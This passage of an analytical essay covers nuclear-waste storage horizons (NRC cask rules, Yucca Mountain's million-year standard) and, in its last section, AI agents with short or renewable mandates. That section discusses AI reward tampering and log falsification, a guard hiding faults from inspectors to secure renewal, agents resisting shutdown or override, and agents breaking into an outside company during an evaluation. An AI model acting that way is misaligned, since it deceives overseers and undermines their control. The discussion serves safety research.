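Rod Adams, a nuclear advocate and former naval engineer officer, took the NRC's finding as a reason to give up on a repository. He argues that the necessary controls are simple, and that people will remember how to keep the fuel isolated as long as they can still read. If society did collapse, he adds, spent fuel would be among people's lesser worries. But Macfarlane said, in remarks that AIP published, that the country shouldn't treat safe interim storage as an excuse for making no progress on a repository.

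Adams may be right that survivors of a collapse would have worse problems, but the protection goal would still have failed. He also underestimates the job in his point about reading. Repacking the fuel every century takes a shielded building, trained workers and a lot of money, and a society could lose any of these while still being able to read.

The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a campaign group, objects to a footnote in which the NRC called the loss of institutional controls "a remote and speculative occurrence". The group says the waste will last 500,000 years or more, while the NRC was about 40 years old when the group was writing. This comparison shows how little experience anyone has of such periods, but not that the NRC will disappear soon or that nothing would replace it.

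Whether a loss of institutional control is remote depends on how long the fuel is stored. If "remote" means a chance of no more than 1%, the average rate of loss can be no higher than about once in 6,000 years for 60 years of storage, or once in 16,000 years for 160 years. For indefinite storage, the rate would have to be zero. Calling the loss of control remote is therefore a much stronger claim about institutions for indefinite storage than for 60 years.

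The NRC assumed that the controls would continue, so it left out the loss of those controls, the threat that a longer horizon makes most important. Its ratings therefore describe the safety of indefinite storage only if the controls last indefinitely. Flint's proposal to stipulate a power source outside a system has the same effect, since any conclusion then holds only while the power stays on.

### How long institutions last

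*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that national constitutions since 1789 have typically lasted about 19 years. At that rate, a country would go through about three constitutions in 60 years and eight in 160. The American constitution, in force since 1789, is a rare exception.

States last longer, but not for as long as nuclear waste stays dangerous. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that 41 ancient empires lasted about 220 years on average, and that an old empire was no more likely to end in a given year than a young one. An institution with the same constant rate of collapse would have a 76% chance of surviving 60 years, a 48% chance of surviving 160 years and a 1% chance of surviving 1,000 years. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and colleagues studied hundreds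 of premodern states and found instead that the risk of ending rose steeply for about the first two centuries and then levelled off. Neither result transfers neatly to a modern state, but both suggest that the chance of a state ending within several centuries is not remote.

Still, some protection can continue after a government falls. The Soviet Union began building the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, Ukraine inherited it in 1991 and Russian forces seized it in 2022. The seizure put the fuel in serious danger, but staff kept cooling it under all three authorities. The Dutch water board of Rijnland dates from the 13th century. It predates the Dutch state and has outlived several forms of government. Its work is local, and the people who pay for it would soon notice if it stopped.

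Radioactive material can also be left unguarded without a revolution or other political upheaval. When a private radiotherapy clinic in Goiânia, Brazil, moved to new premises in 1985, it left behind a machine containing caesium-137. Two years later, scavengers took the machine apart, and four people died from the radiation. A row of casks weighing more than 100 tonnes each is much harder to abandon than a clinic's machine.

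Institutional change therefore doesn't fit the pattern in premises 1 and 2, in which a longer horizon brings in rare threats that start far away. A new constitution every 19 years is frequent enough to matter to someone guarding fuel for 60 years, and a company can go bankrupt or a regulator lose its budget at any time. A longer horizon instead increases the number of times that one set of people must hand over the fuel, the knowledge and the money to another.

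Suppose a difficult handover happens every 20 years, and each has a 99.9% chance of going well. The risk per handover stays the same, but the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of handovers, from 0.3% over 60 years to 0.8% over 160 and 39% over 10,000.

If one caretaker fails to hand over responsibility to the next, the fuel may not be damaged right away. A cask needs no electricity, so it can last through years of political disorder, unlike a reactor's cooling pumps. Corrosion becomes a danger only if the gap in care lasts longer than the cask does. If a working government returns after 15 years, it can resume inspections and repair what has rusted. The cask offers less protection against theft during such a gap, because a theft takes far less than 15 years.

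### The later court challenge

New York and other states, the Prairie Island community and environmental groups returned to the D.C. Circuit to challenge the 2014 rule. They argued that it was unreasonable to assume that institutional controls would be permanent, that all fuel would be out of the pools within 60 years, and that companies would replace the casks every 100 years.

The D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge in June 2016. Sentelle again wrote the opinion, which found the assumption about institutions "both reasonable and necessary" and accepted the NRC's finding that the chance of losing control was remote. In 2012 he had refused to let the agency ignore the possibility that a repository would never be built, but by then the country had been failing to build one for decades, and it had no comparable record of abandoning nuclear fuel.

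The court had to decide whether the NRC had been arbitrary, not whether it was right, and judges defer heavily to the agency's technical predictions. Its ruling that the assumption is lawful therefore doesn't make the assumption more probable. That same year, Melzer's *Nuclear Stalemate* (2016) called indefinite storage above ground safe but temporary, a "Band-Aid" on a serious wound.

### Licences that expire while the fuel stays

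The NRC licenses separate storage sites for spent fuel for up to 40 years and can renew each licence for up to 40 more at a time. To get a renewal, a company has to show that its casks will keep working for the new term and explain how it will monitor and repair them as they age. Companies that store fuel at their own reactors can instead use a general licence that comes with the reactor licence, provided the NRC has approved the cask design. Those approvals also need periodic renewal.

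These storage periods can be renewed, which works well against slow physical decay. The people deciding on a renewal in 2066 will be able to inspect a steel container, use 40 more years of research and replace the container if necessary, so nobody in 2026 has to prove that it will resist corrosion until 2186.

Renewal offers much less protection against the possible loss of the institutions that guard the fuel. A regulator can use renewal to check whether a company has enough money and staff for the coming term, but the process requires a working regulator and a company that can apply. If either disappears, no review will take place to reveal the problem.

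Refusing to renew a licence also doesn't end the duty to protect the fuel, because the fuel has to stay until another site can take it. Under the NRC's rules, a company remains responsible for the fuel after its licence expires, until the agency formally terminates the licence. The regulator can demand better casks or stronger fences, but it can't choose to have no storage. The fixed term is therefore a deadline for reviewing the storage, and protection has to last for as long as the fuel has nowhere else to go.

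Licence renewals don't cover the very long run either. The 2014 rule settled the environmental effects of continued storage for all sites at once, and anyone who wants to reopen them in a particular licensing case needs a waiver. This avoids repeating the same argument at dozens of sites. But the NRC said it had no schedule for revisiting the rule and would do so when significant events called for it. The Dutch, by contrast, review their flood standards every 12 years whether or not there has been a flood. The NRC regularly reviews American storage licences, but only for the next term. The assumption about institutions has no review date, so in that respect renewal puts off dealing with the long-run threat.

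A recent dispute concerned who should guard the fuel in the meantime. In 2021 the NRC gave a private company, Interim Storage Partners, a 40-year licence to store up to 5,000 tonnes of spent fuel in west Texas, far from the reactors it came from. Texas and a local landowner challenged the licence, and a federal appeals court cancelled it. In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *NRC v. Texas*, holding that the challengers had no right to sue because they hadn't been parties to the NRC's licensing proceeding. The majority didn't decide whether the law allows the agency to license private storage away from reactors, but the three dissenting justices thought it doesn't.

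Moving the fuel to one site would reduce the number of places that need guards, but that site would still need them until a repository opens. Storage would also depend more on one company and one state's politics. Texas passed a law against such storage in 2021.

The regulator is changing too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, including those on environmental reviews, which contain the 2014 storage rule. Orders like this can be expected over 60 years. Cask storage can continue under different rules as long as each new version leaves someone with the duty, money and authority to replace the casks.

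## Yucca Mountain: from 10,000 years to one million

Congress planned to bury America's spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain, a ridge of volcanic ash in the Nevada desert about 100 miles northwest of Las Vegas. In 2001 the federal government required the repository to meet radiation limits for 10,000 years. In 2008 it extended that period to one million years. The mountain and the waste stayed the same, so comparing the two requirements comes close to isolating the effect of a longer period.

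The Department of Energy would build and run the repository. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the radiation limits, and the NRC decides whether the department's plans meet them.

### Protection without a guard

The department planned to put the waste in metal packages in tunnels inside the mountain, with titanium shields to keep off dripping water, and then close the repository permanently. According to EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), which announced the longer period, nobody expects to maintain the repository after it closes. Water will slowly seep through the rock, corrode the packages and carry radioactive material down into the groundwater, which takes thousands of years to reach the people of Amargosa Valley, to the south.

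The protection goal limits the yearly radiation dose to a hypothetical resident who lives as people in Amargosa Valley do today, but whose habits and location would expose them to more radiation from a leak than most of their neighbours. The goal can therefore still be met if the waste packages fail, as long as little enough of the waste reaches that resident.

A closed repository has only its barriers, so its designers must consider every threat before they seal the tunnels. Nobody will be there to deal with one that they missed, whereas a reactor operator can order more diesel during a power cut and a Dutch water board can raise a dike that no longer meets its standard. The advantage is that the barriers need no electricity, salaries or working government.

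It also moves the danger to later people. EPA points out that the repository might contain all the waste through hundreds of generations who don't know it exists, then pose the greatest risk to people who are also unaware of it.

### Features, events and processes

To show that the repository would meet the limits, the department had to carry out a performance assessment, a computer model of how the site might change and how much radiation would reach people. The assessment starts with a long list of "features, events and processes". A feature is a characteristic of the site or the design, such as a crack in the rock. An event, such as an earthquake, happens at a particular time, while a process, such as corrosion, is continuous. At this stage the list covers anything that could happen, however unlikely.

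The department then had to shorten the list. Under the 2001 rule, it left out anything "very unlikely", defined as having less than one chance in 10,000 of occurring within 10,000 years. It could also leave out more probable items if doing so wouldn't significantly change the results.

Everything else went into the model. The department runs the model many times, varying uncertain quantities such as the flow of water. Each run gives a radiation dose for every year of one possible future, and the NRC compares the average dose across the runs with the limit.

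### Why the horizon grew

EPA's original dose limit covered only the first 10,000 years because projections become less certain further ahead. The department had to continue its calculations until the dose peaked, but no limit applied to the later results. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain* (2008), the department had projected that releases would peak after about 400,000 years, long after the limit ended. A village that needs its well for only 50 days can reasonably ignore slow pollution, but people could still be living in Amargosa Valley when the waste reached them.

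Nevada and several environmental groups sued. A 1992 law required EPA's limits to be "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy had reported in 1995 that there was no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years or any other number. It recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, as long as the geology was still stable enough to model, which it thought would be true for about a million years.

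In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because it conflicted with this advice. The court did not find the 15-millirem dose limit too weak. Some commenters on EPA's next proposal thought the agency could have kept the 10,000-year period with a better justification, but EPA decided that extending it was the most direct response to the ruling.

The Academy called the geology stable in the sense that geologists can put limits on how much it will change, even though it does move. The nearest important fault slips by about 0.02 millimetres a year, which adds up to 20 centimetres in 10,000 years and 20 metres in a million.

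Some commenters wanted a period of up to ten million years. EPA replied that nobody could know how long the geology would stay stable, and that people could argue endlessly about a vague end date in a licensing hearing. It therefore set the limit at exactly one million years, the point beyond which it no longer trusted the calculations. The greatest risk might still come later, but the Academy thought that models would be of little use once the geology had changed.

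### One chance in 100 million a year

The original cut-off rate comes from dividing the tolerance for a single event by the horizon:

10⁻⁴ / 10⁴ years = 10⁻⁸ a year, or one chance in 100 million.

If EPA had kept the same tolerance for the longer horizon, the cut-off would have fallen by a factor of 100:

10⁻⁴ / 10⁶ years = 10⁻¹⁰ a year, or one chance in 10 billion.

Several commenters asked for this, but EPA kept the cut-off at 10⁻⁸ and rewrote it purely as a yearly rate. An event just below the cut-off has about a 0.01% chance of happening within 10,000 years and about a 1% chance within a million. EPA had in effect switched from a whole-horizon tolerance to a yearly one, like that in the Dutch flood standards, so the department didn't have to consider rarer events when the horizon was extended.

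One of EPA's reasons was that the Academy didn't want highly improbable events to rule out a good site and had suggested that a volcanic threat of about 10⁻⁸ a year might be small enough to neglect. EPA also argued that estimating even rarer events would be mostly speculation. The rocks at the site are only 10 to 12 million years old, and an event with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ a year would probably not have happened even once in the Earth's roughly 4.6 billion years.

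The argument from the Earth's age is weaker than it seems, because the rate applies to one small site. If an event strikes a random 5-square-kilometre patch of the Earth once a century, its rate at any particular patch of that size is about 10⁻¹⁰ a year. Such an event isn't hypothetical, and scientists could estimate its rate using evidence from other places.

The age of the local rocks is a better reason, at least for threats such as volcanic eruptions, whose rate depends on the local geology. But it also casts doubt on the cut-off that EPA kept. An event with a rate of 10⁻⁸ a year has only about a 10% chance of having occurred at the site during the last 10 million years, so its absence from the rocks can't show whether its rate is above or below the cut-off. EPA admitted that even this cut-off was a significant challenge for today's science.

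Other commenters wanted no cut-off. They argued that the model multiplies the effect of each event by its probability, so very improbable events would hardly change the result. EPA feared that having no cut-off would open the licensing hearing to unlimited speculation.

The commenters' arithmetic also implies that excluding a single event usually matters little. An event just below the cut-off has a 1% chance of happening within the million years. Even if its damage is permanent, it adds to the average dose at most 1% of the dose it would cause. To reach the later limit of 100 millirem a year by itself, it would have to expose the resident to 10,000 millirem a year, twice what American rules allow a radiation worker. But the model could leave out many such events, and their risks add up.

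Rare disasters affect the result only because the NRC uses the average dose across runs. In 2005 EPA proposed using the median for the period after 10,000 years, so that a few extreme runs couldn't dominate. If one run in 100 gives a dose of 10,000 millirem and the rest give none, the average is 100 millirem but the median is zero. Commenters objected that the median would hide such cases, and EPA went back to the average, as the Academy had recommended.

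The longer horizon had an odder effect on a second cut-off, the one for "unlikely" events. The department leaves these events out of two narrower tests, one for groundwater and one for people drilling into the repository. In a Federal Register rule (2002), the NRC set the upper boundary at 10⁻⁵ a year because an event with that probability has about a 10% chance of occurring within 10,000 years. EPA had recommended 10⁻⁶, but the NRC replied that an event with only a 1% chance over that period was neither expected nor likely.

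| Yearly rate | Chance within 10,000 years | Chance within one million years | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | almost 100% | considered in every test |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | lowest rate considered in every test |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 63% | left out of the drilling and groundwater tests |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | lowest rate considered in the main test |
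| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% | left out of every test |

The groundwater limits still end after 10,000 years, so the NRC's reasoning holds for them. But the drilling test now covers a million years and still leaves out events with an annual probability below 10⁻⁵. An event that happens once in 200,000 years on average therefore counts as "unlikely" in that test, although it has a 99% chance of happening within the million years.

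### What the longer horizon brought in

Most of the packages might well survive for 10,000 years, but over a million years the dose depends mainly on when they fail. EPA still let the department leave a process out of its dose calculations for the whole million years if the process made no significant difference in the first 10,000. To avoid missing processes that become important only later, the agency's 2005 proposal listed four threats that the department would have to examine for the whole period, and the final rule kept them. Some critics still thought the rule could leave out important processes.

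Corrosion is the clearest example of a threat that takes a long time to do serious damage. A metal wall 2 centimetres thick that lost a ten-thousandth of a millimetre each year would be only 1 millimetre thinner after 10,000 years, but it would be gone after 200,000. EPA required the department to include general corrosion, which eats away the whole surface, because it could eventually open the packages wide, whereas small holes let water in but release the waste only slowly.

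The agency expected strong earthquakes at various times within the million years. These could shake the packages or bring down the tunnels on top of them. They could also raise the groundwater, though the Academy thought it would probably rise by 20 metres at most.

The department must also consider a volcano breaking through the repository, the only scenario that would throw waste directly into the open. Published estimates of the rate run from 10⁻⁶ a year down to 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The highest gives a 1% chance over 10,000 years and 63% over a million. The lowest gives 0.05% over a million years. The cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year lies between these estimates, so the choice of estimate determines whether volcanoes have to be considered. EPA excluded eruptions as large as those that created the mountain 12 to 14 million years ago, because nothing like them had happened there in the last 10 million years.

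A wetter climate would send more water through the tunnels. Nobody can predict when wet and dry periods will come over a million years, so EPA allowed the department to assume a constant climate after year 10,000. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009), each model run assumes that a constant amount of water, between 10 and 100 millimetres a year, passes down through the rock. The average is 37 millimetres. Some commenters thought a changing climate could have different effects from a constant one. EPA answered that the effects would depend heavily on whether the packages happened to fail in a wet or a dry period.

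The department later reviewed the processes it had dropped and concluded that none would matter much after 10,000 years either. Some were less important than a process already in the model, and others would weaken as the waste cooled. The review is useful evidence, but the department wanted the licence. EPA considered letting the NRC add further processes if they would significantly affect the peak dose, but decided against this to prevent open-ended speculation.

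Corrosion, earthquakes and volcanoes do their damage at the site. Climate change has distant causes, but it threatens the waste only through the water that enters the mountain. The longer horizon therefore mainly added slow processes and rare local events, which gives little support to premise 2, that rarer threats tend to start farther away. It isn't strong evidence against the premise either, because the rules excluded most distant human causes from the start.

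### Threats left out because nobody can predict them

Section 197.15 of EPA's rule bars the department from projecting changes in society, human biology, knowledge, technology or the living environment. The department must assume that all of these stay as they were when it applied for the licence. Its model may include changes in the climate, geology and groundwater.

The main test also excludes every kind of human intrusion into the repository. A separate test covers one prescribed scenario in which people drill into the waste. The department has to work out the earliest time when a package would be so decayed that drillers could go through it without noticing. It then calculates the resulting dose, which has to meet the same limits as in the main test. Nobody has to estimate how likely the drilling is, because the test assumes that it happens. The NRC explained in the Federal Register that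 the purpose of this test is to find out how robust the repository is.

According to the Congressional Research Service, these exclusions were made because the Academy found no scientific basis for predicting human behaviour thousands of years ahead. This is very different from leaving out an eruption because it has less than one chance in 100 million of happening in a year. Society will almost certainly change within a million years, given that hardly anyone farmed 10,000 years ago.

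Assuming that society stays as it is now could make the results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Doctors may learn to cure every cancer that radiation causes, or a city may grow up over the contaminated groundwater. No one can reliably assign a rate to such possibilities, so a cut-off can't be used to decide which ones to consider. The assumption at least makes it possible to compare designs, but a good result shows only that the repository would protect people who live as Nevadans do today.

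The study of cask storage assumed that institutions would continue, so it left out institutional failure, the most important threat to a system that needs guards. A repository depends much less on the society around it. A war or revolution 100,000 years after the last worker has left would not affect a waste package unless it led somebody to dig. Leaving out political change therefore matters less here than in the storage study, but leaving out most kinds of digging matters more.

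Some commenters cited research suggesting that human influence on the climate could delay the next ice age by about 500,000 years. EPA kept its assumption of a constant climate, reasoning that further research couldn't remove the uncertainty. The delay wouldn't necessarily make the repository more dangerous, because a drier future might mean less water in the tunnels.

The designers of a passive system must settle these questions in advance, while the owners of a cask can postpone a decision until the next licence renewal, when they will know more. At Yucca Mountain the regulators had to write down which events were too rare to count, which conditions they would treat as constant and when the calculation would stop. That made their choices easy to see, and Nevada could challenge one of them in court.

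### A weaker limit after 10,000 years

EPA limits the dose from the repository to 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and 100 millirem a year after that. By a widely used estimate, the average American receives about 300 millirem a year from natural sources. The agency had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period, based on the difference in natural radiation between Amargosa Valley and Colorado, but dropped the idea after heavy criticism.

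EPA estimates that the yearly risk of a fatal cancer is about 1 in 116,000 at the lower limit and 1 in 17,000 at the higher one. The risk at the lower limit is close to the Dutch ceiling of 1 in 100,000 a year for dying in a flood, and the risk at the higher limit is almost six times that ceiling. A person exposed to the higher limit of 100 millirem a year for 70 years would have about a 4 in 1,000 chance of a fatal cancer. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics said that regulators would never accept such a risk today and that the rule openly gave future generations less protection.

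EPA argued that 100 millirem is internationally accepted as a safe limit for the public, and that a model can't reliably distinguish 15 millirem from 100 so far ahead. It tested the second claim with a simplified model of the site, in which just enough waste packages had failed to give an average dose of 15 millirem in year 10,000. From then until the peak dose, the gap between the low and high results grew about a hundredfold, even though no more packages failed.

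This shows that the projections become less reliable, not that later people should have to accept a higher dose. France dealt with the same problem by keeping its limit of 25 millirem after 10,000 years but treating it as a reference value rather than a strict test. EPA rejected a soft target because a future design might exceed it by any amount for any reason. That is a fair point, but a strict limit of 100 millirem still allows more radiation than one of 15.

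The international limit of 100 millirem is also meant to cover a person's exposure from all man-made sources combined, excluding medicine and work. Regulators normally allow any single site only part of it. EPA let the repository use the whole amount because there were no other significant sources nearby. That reasoning again depends on the area staying as it is.

Robert Fri, who had chaired the Academy's committee, offered a different defence. He told the Senate in 2006 that keeping the 15 millirem limit for a million years could make the test excessively cautious, because the rule already assumed that somebody would live where the contamination was worst. The Academy had preferred to estimate how likely that was. This is a better argument for relaxing some part of the test, but it doesn't explain why the new limit should be 100 millirem.

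The change resembles an unusual discount on the future. If we treat the ratio of 15 to 100 as a weight, people after year 10,000 count for 15% as much as people before it. A constant discount rate of 0.019% a year would give the same weight in year 10,000, but by year one million the weight would be practically zero. EPA's weight stays at 15% until year one million, then drops to zero.

The department may not have needed the weaker limit. In 2008 it estimated that the average dose would peak at 2 millirem a year during the million years, well below both limits. It warned that the figure could change if the NRC rejected some of its assumptions. Nevada doubted that anyone could prove a design safe for so long.

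### The project in 2026

The NRC has never decided whether the repository meets the million-year standard. The Department of Energy abandoned its application in 2010, but the application is still pending. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse*, the licensing hearing is suspended, construction is not authorized and there is no opening date. Federal law still names Yucca Mountain as the country's repository for spent fuel. Patteson (2026) reports in *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* that more than 95,000 tonnes of nuclear waste have accumulated around the country.

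On 28 July 2026 the department announced preliminary agreements with Utah, Tennessee, Oklahoma, Louisiana and Idaho. The five states could host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which would make fuel as well as dispose of it, according to the Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’*. A week later, Nevada's two senators reintroduced a bill to cancel the Yucca Mountain designation and end the licensing process. The Pahrump Valley Times' *Nevada senators want to ensure Yucca Mountain nuclear repository ‘remains dead’* reports that the department expects Congress will have to change the law.

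The million-year standard applies only to Yucca Mountain, and EPA wrote that it shouldn't serve as a precedent. The agency's general standards for nuclear waste repositories still cover 10,000 years. Unless EPA changes them, a repository in Utah could take the same fuel but would have to meet the standards for only one hundredth as long.

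## AI agents with short or renewable mandates

EPA had to lengthen the time horizon at Yucca Mountain, partly because the worst releases would come after the original one ended. Some AI researchers want to do the opposite and build AI systems whose goals all end soon. They reason that a system whose goals cover only the next hour has no use for a plan that takes years to succeed, including a plan to take control away from people.

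### The case for short-term systems

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made this case in 2022. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with software or a bridge design. Running a company is long-term, because nobody can tell whether a strategy is good until it has played out. The distinction depends on how soon people can check the work, not how long it lasts. Designing a bridge is short-term even if the bridge stands for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it.

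Barak and Edelman accept that someone might build a powerful AI with harmful long-term goals, but argue that it would have to beat people helped by powerful short-term AI systems. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with AI engineers and a human chief executive, because the world is too chaotic to predict far ahead. Beyond some point, the best forecast is no better than a rule of thumb, so extra intelligence helps an engineer more than a chief executive.

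A later experiment partly supports them. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI agents run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. Only three of the models ever finished with more than that, and a rule-based program without a language model beat them all. But the models that were better at inferring hidden facts and forecasting delayed effects also earned more, so skill helped even over 500 days. Better models may well overtake the program.

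Barak and Edelman also expected developers to train powerful systems on short-term rewards, which would give those systems no particular reason to acquire long-term goals. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens those that earn rewards. Distant rewards are harder to reach. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, the system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time and 1,000 steps 0.004% of the time.

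Barak and Edelman give the example of an AI programmer that also writes the tests for its future code. It might write a faulty test, accept a low score for it, and then get high scores on every later task. They think the AI wouldn't do this as long as training rewards each task separately rather than the total.

One weakness of the proposal is that the longest horizon over which developers can train a system may keep growing. If companies always build systems with the longest horizon they can manage, today's short horizons give no lasting protection. Developers would have to deliberately choose shorter horizons and find ways to do long tasks with them.

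Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, expects strong pressure against limiting AI systems to short-term goals, because companies want things like maximum profit over the next year. But he thinks much of the research needed to make AI safe doesn't require long-term goals. For example, a system can look for bugs in a codebase or run a short experiment, and receive its reward soon afterwards.

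A short-term AI system can serve a long plan. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year but doesn't know how. They ask an AI for the next step, reward it immediately if the step looks good, take the step and ask again. If they can recognise a good step, the AI's best way to earn its reward is to suggest good steps. The person holds the year-long goal, and the AI works more like a succession of agents with very short mandates.

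A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A purely short-term system has no reason of its own to care about that bomb, or about whether the drinking water will be safe in a century. Guarding against such dangers therefore relies heavily on the judgement of its overseers, who have to notice them and withhold the reward.

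Carlsmith also concedes that some long tasks may be too hard for people even to check, and that training systems directly for the long term may work better. Someone could also turn a powerful short-term system into a long-term one fairly easily, and developers may not be able to control which goals a system ends up with. Research on that last problem has begun. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports that several methods of finding where a language model encodes its preferences about time identified the same components. If this holds for other models, developers might be able to check a system's time horizon without inferring it from behaviour.

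### How corrections can lengthen a horizon

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agrees that deliberately focusing on narrow, short-term systems could provide more time. He mainly objects that training can lengthen a system's time horizon even when nobody wants it to.

Suppose a company is training an AI to write software. It could have people read the code and reward whatever looks right, or it could run the code and base the reward on server load and user reports in the first hour. Christiano expects companies to prefer running the code, because they learn more from it than from reading. But this also rewards code that deletes complaints or falsifies the logs, as long as the first hour looks good.

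Some days later, the company discovers the tampering because users complain by another route or stop coming back. It labels the case as bad behaviour and uses it in the next round of training. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that the company would later discover. In the second case, its goal must extend to what people find out days later, so the correction has turned a one-hour goal into a longer one.

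Selection can also favor AI systems with longer horizons. Christiano supposes that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones, and that the short-term ones take every quick opportunity to tamper. If each round of correction removes 90% of the systems that tamper, the share with long-term goals rises from 5% to 34% after one round and 84% after two.

Christiano guessed there was about a 40% chance of a significant tampering problem if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. One objection is that tampering would hurt a company's customers and profits, so the company would deal with it properly. Christiano replies that further training can quickly remove any failure common enough to affect profits, whether or not it removes the underlying motive. He thinks developers could probably measure whether the motive remained, but might not agree on the answer in time.

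An AI system may develop longer horizons if the company uses late discoveries as training data. If the company used them only to decide whether to keep the system, it would not train the system to look further ahead, but choosing among many systems this way could still favour those with longer horizons.

### What a fast system can do in a short term

A deadline rules out only the slow ways an AI agent could gain control. A program that works 1,000 times as fast as a person can do about four years of full-time work (8,000 hours) in an eight-hour shift. It still has to wait for deliveries, construction and elections, but an eight-hour limit wouldn't stop it from breaking into other computers.

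A short term also does little to keep a computer program's effects nearby, because a message can cross the world in under a second, whereas polluted groundwater may take 400 days to reach a well. Keeping an agent's effects local requires restricting its connections as well as its time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents working on a bounded evaluation had broken into an outside company, Hugging Face. The incident shows that a bounded task can have distant effects, but it isn't evidence about how the length of a protection goal affects behaviour, because the agents didn't have such a goal.

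### Thirty one-year terms

Renewal is meant to combine a short horizon with lasting protection. Suppose an old dam upstream of a greenhouse has a 1% chance of bursting each year, and a burst would destroy the greenhouse, a loss of 100 units. The guard can pay 3 units once to have the dam permanently repaired.

A guard that counts only the coming year expects the repair to save 1% of 100 units, or 1 unit. That is less than the repair costs, so it declines. If someone renews its mandate, it faces the same choice the next year and declines again. Over 30 years, the chance of a burst is

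1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%.

A guard that counts all 30 years therefore expects the repair to save about 26 units, so it makes the repair. Even a four-year term would be long enough to justify the repair, since the expected saving is 3.9 units over four years, compared with just under 3 units over three years.

A guard with one-year terms that declines to act 30 times leaves the greenhouse with the same 26% chance of destruction, even though each decision was right by the standard of its own term. The short terms kept the guard's concerns local, as their designers intended, but did not make the dam any less dangerous.

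Whoever renews the mandate is now responsible for the long-run threat. They could pay for the repair from a separate budget, or spread the cost so that the guard pays 0.1 units in each of the 30 terms. Either way, they have to know about the dam and look further ahead than the guard does. Dutch flood reviews and American storage licences also rely on someone doing this at renewal. If renewal is automated, perhaps nobody will do this. A guard with no interest in later years has no reason to mention the dam, so its mandate should require it to report the threats it decides not to deal with.

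### A guard that values being renewed

Suppose instead that the guard cares about the greenhouse for as long as it serves, and expects someone to renew its mandate each year with probability p if the greenhouse is still standing. Let P be the chance that the dam bursts during its service. The dam bursts in the first year with a probability of 1%. Otherwise, if the guard gets another term, it is back where it started. So

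P = 0.01 + 0.99 × p × P, which gives P = 0.01/(1 − 0.99p).

If the chance of renewal is 50%, P is about 2%, and the guard declines the repair. If the chance is 90%, P is about 9%, and the guard makes the repair. The decision changes at a renewal chance of just over 67%. At 97%, the repair is worth 25 units to the guard, almost as much as to a guard with a 30-year term. A guard that cares about its later terms and is confident of getting them therefore acts like one with a long horizon, even though its contract lasts one year.

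A guard might also value renewal itself, perhaps because training rewarded systems that stayed in use. Suppose renewal is worth 50 units to it and has a 50% chance of happening, which gives an expected value of 25 units. Repairing the dam would gain the guard 1.25 units this year, which is 1% of the greenhouse's value plus 1% of those 25 units. If hiding a fault from the inspector would raise the chance of renewal to 90%, the guard would gain about 20 units by hiding it, so it has much more reason to influence the inspector than to repair the dam. Renewable terms can therefore widen a guard's causal neighborhood by giving it an interest in the people who decide on renewal.

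*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar incentive for an agent that is certain of its goal and sees nothing useful in human correction. The possibility that people will override such an agent lowers its chance of success, so it has something to gain from making an override less likely. This applies to any goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time. A short term reduces the incentive without removing it, because people are less likely to intervene over a shorter period. If they have a 0.1% chance of intervening on any given day, they have a 97% chance of doing so at least once in ten years.

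Clark's argument doesn't cover goals that an agent can achieve by delegating the work or by starting an irreversible process that continues without the agent. A guard that could achieve its goal in either way wouldn't need its mandate renewed. But that isn't necessarily safer, because people might find it harder to stop the process than to dismiss the guard.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that depends more directly on the agent's time horizon. Suppose an agent's rewards make shutting down its best choice. The theorem swaps the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. After the swap, shutting down is no longer the best choice if the agent discounts the future little enough. The result requires a long horizon because the agent must give enough weight to rewards from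 later visits. Thorstad objects to the further assumption that training is equally likely to produce either set of rewards. He argues that agents learn from similar situations, so one that has learned to honour shutdown requests will probably honour them in new situations.

Another approach is to train agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which agents collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. The training encouraged them to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, but to choose short and long runs equally often. In Thorstad's example, a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent often learns to press it to collect more coins, while an agent trained this way presses it half the time.

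Thorstad objects that this can waste any amount of value, because the neutral agent presses the button only half the time, no matter how many coins the extra steps would bring. The objection is weaker for a renewable mandate, since someone other than the agent is supposed to decide whether to extend it. But an agent that presses the button half the time is interfering with that decision. A guard that is neutral about renewal also has no more reason to repair the dam than any other guard with a one-year term.

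### A guard that must hand over a working greenhouse

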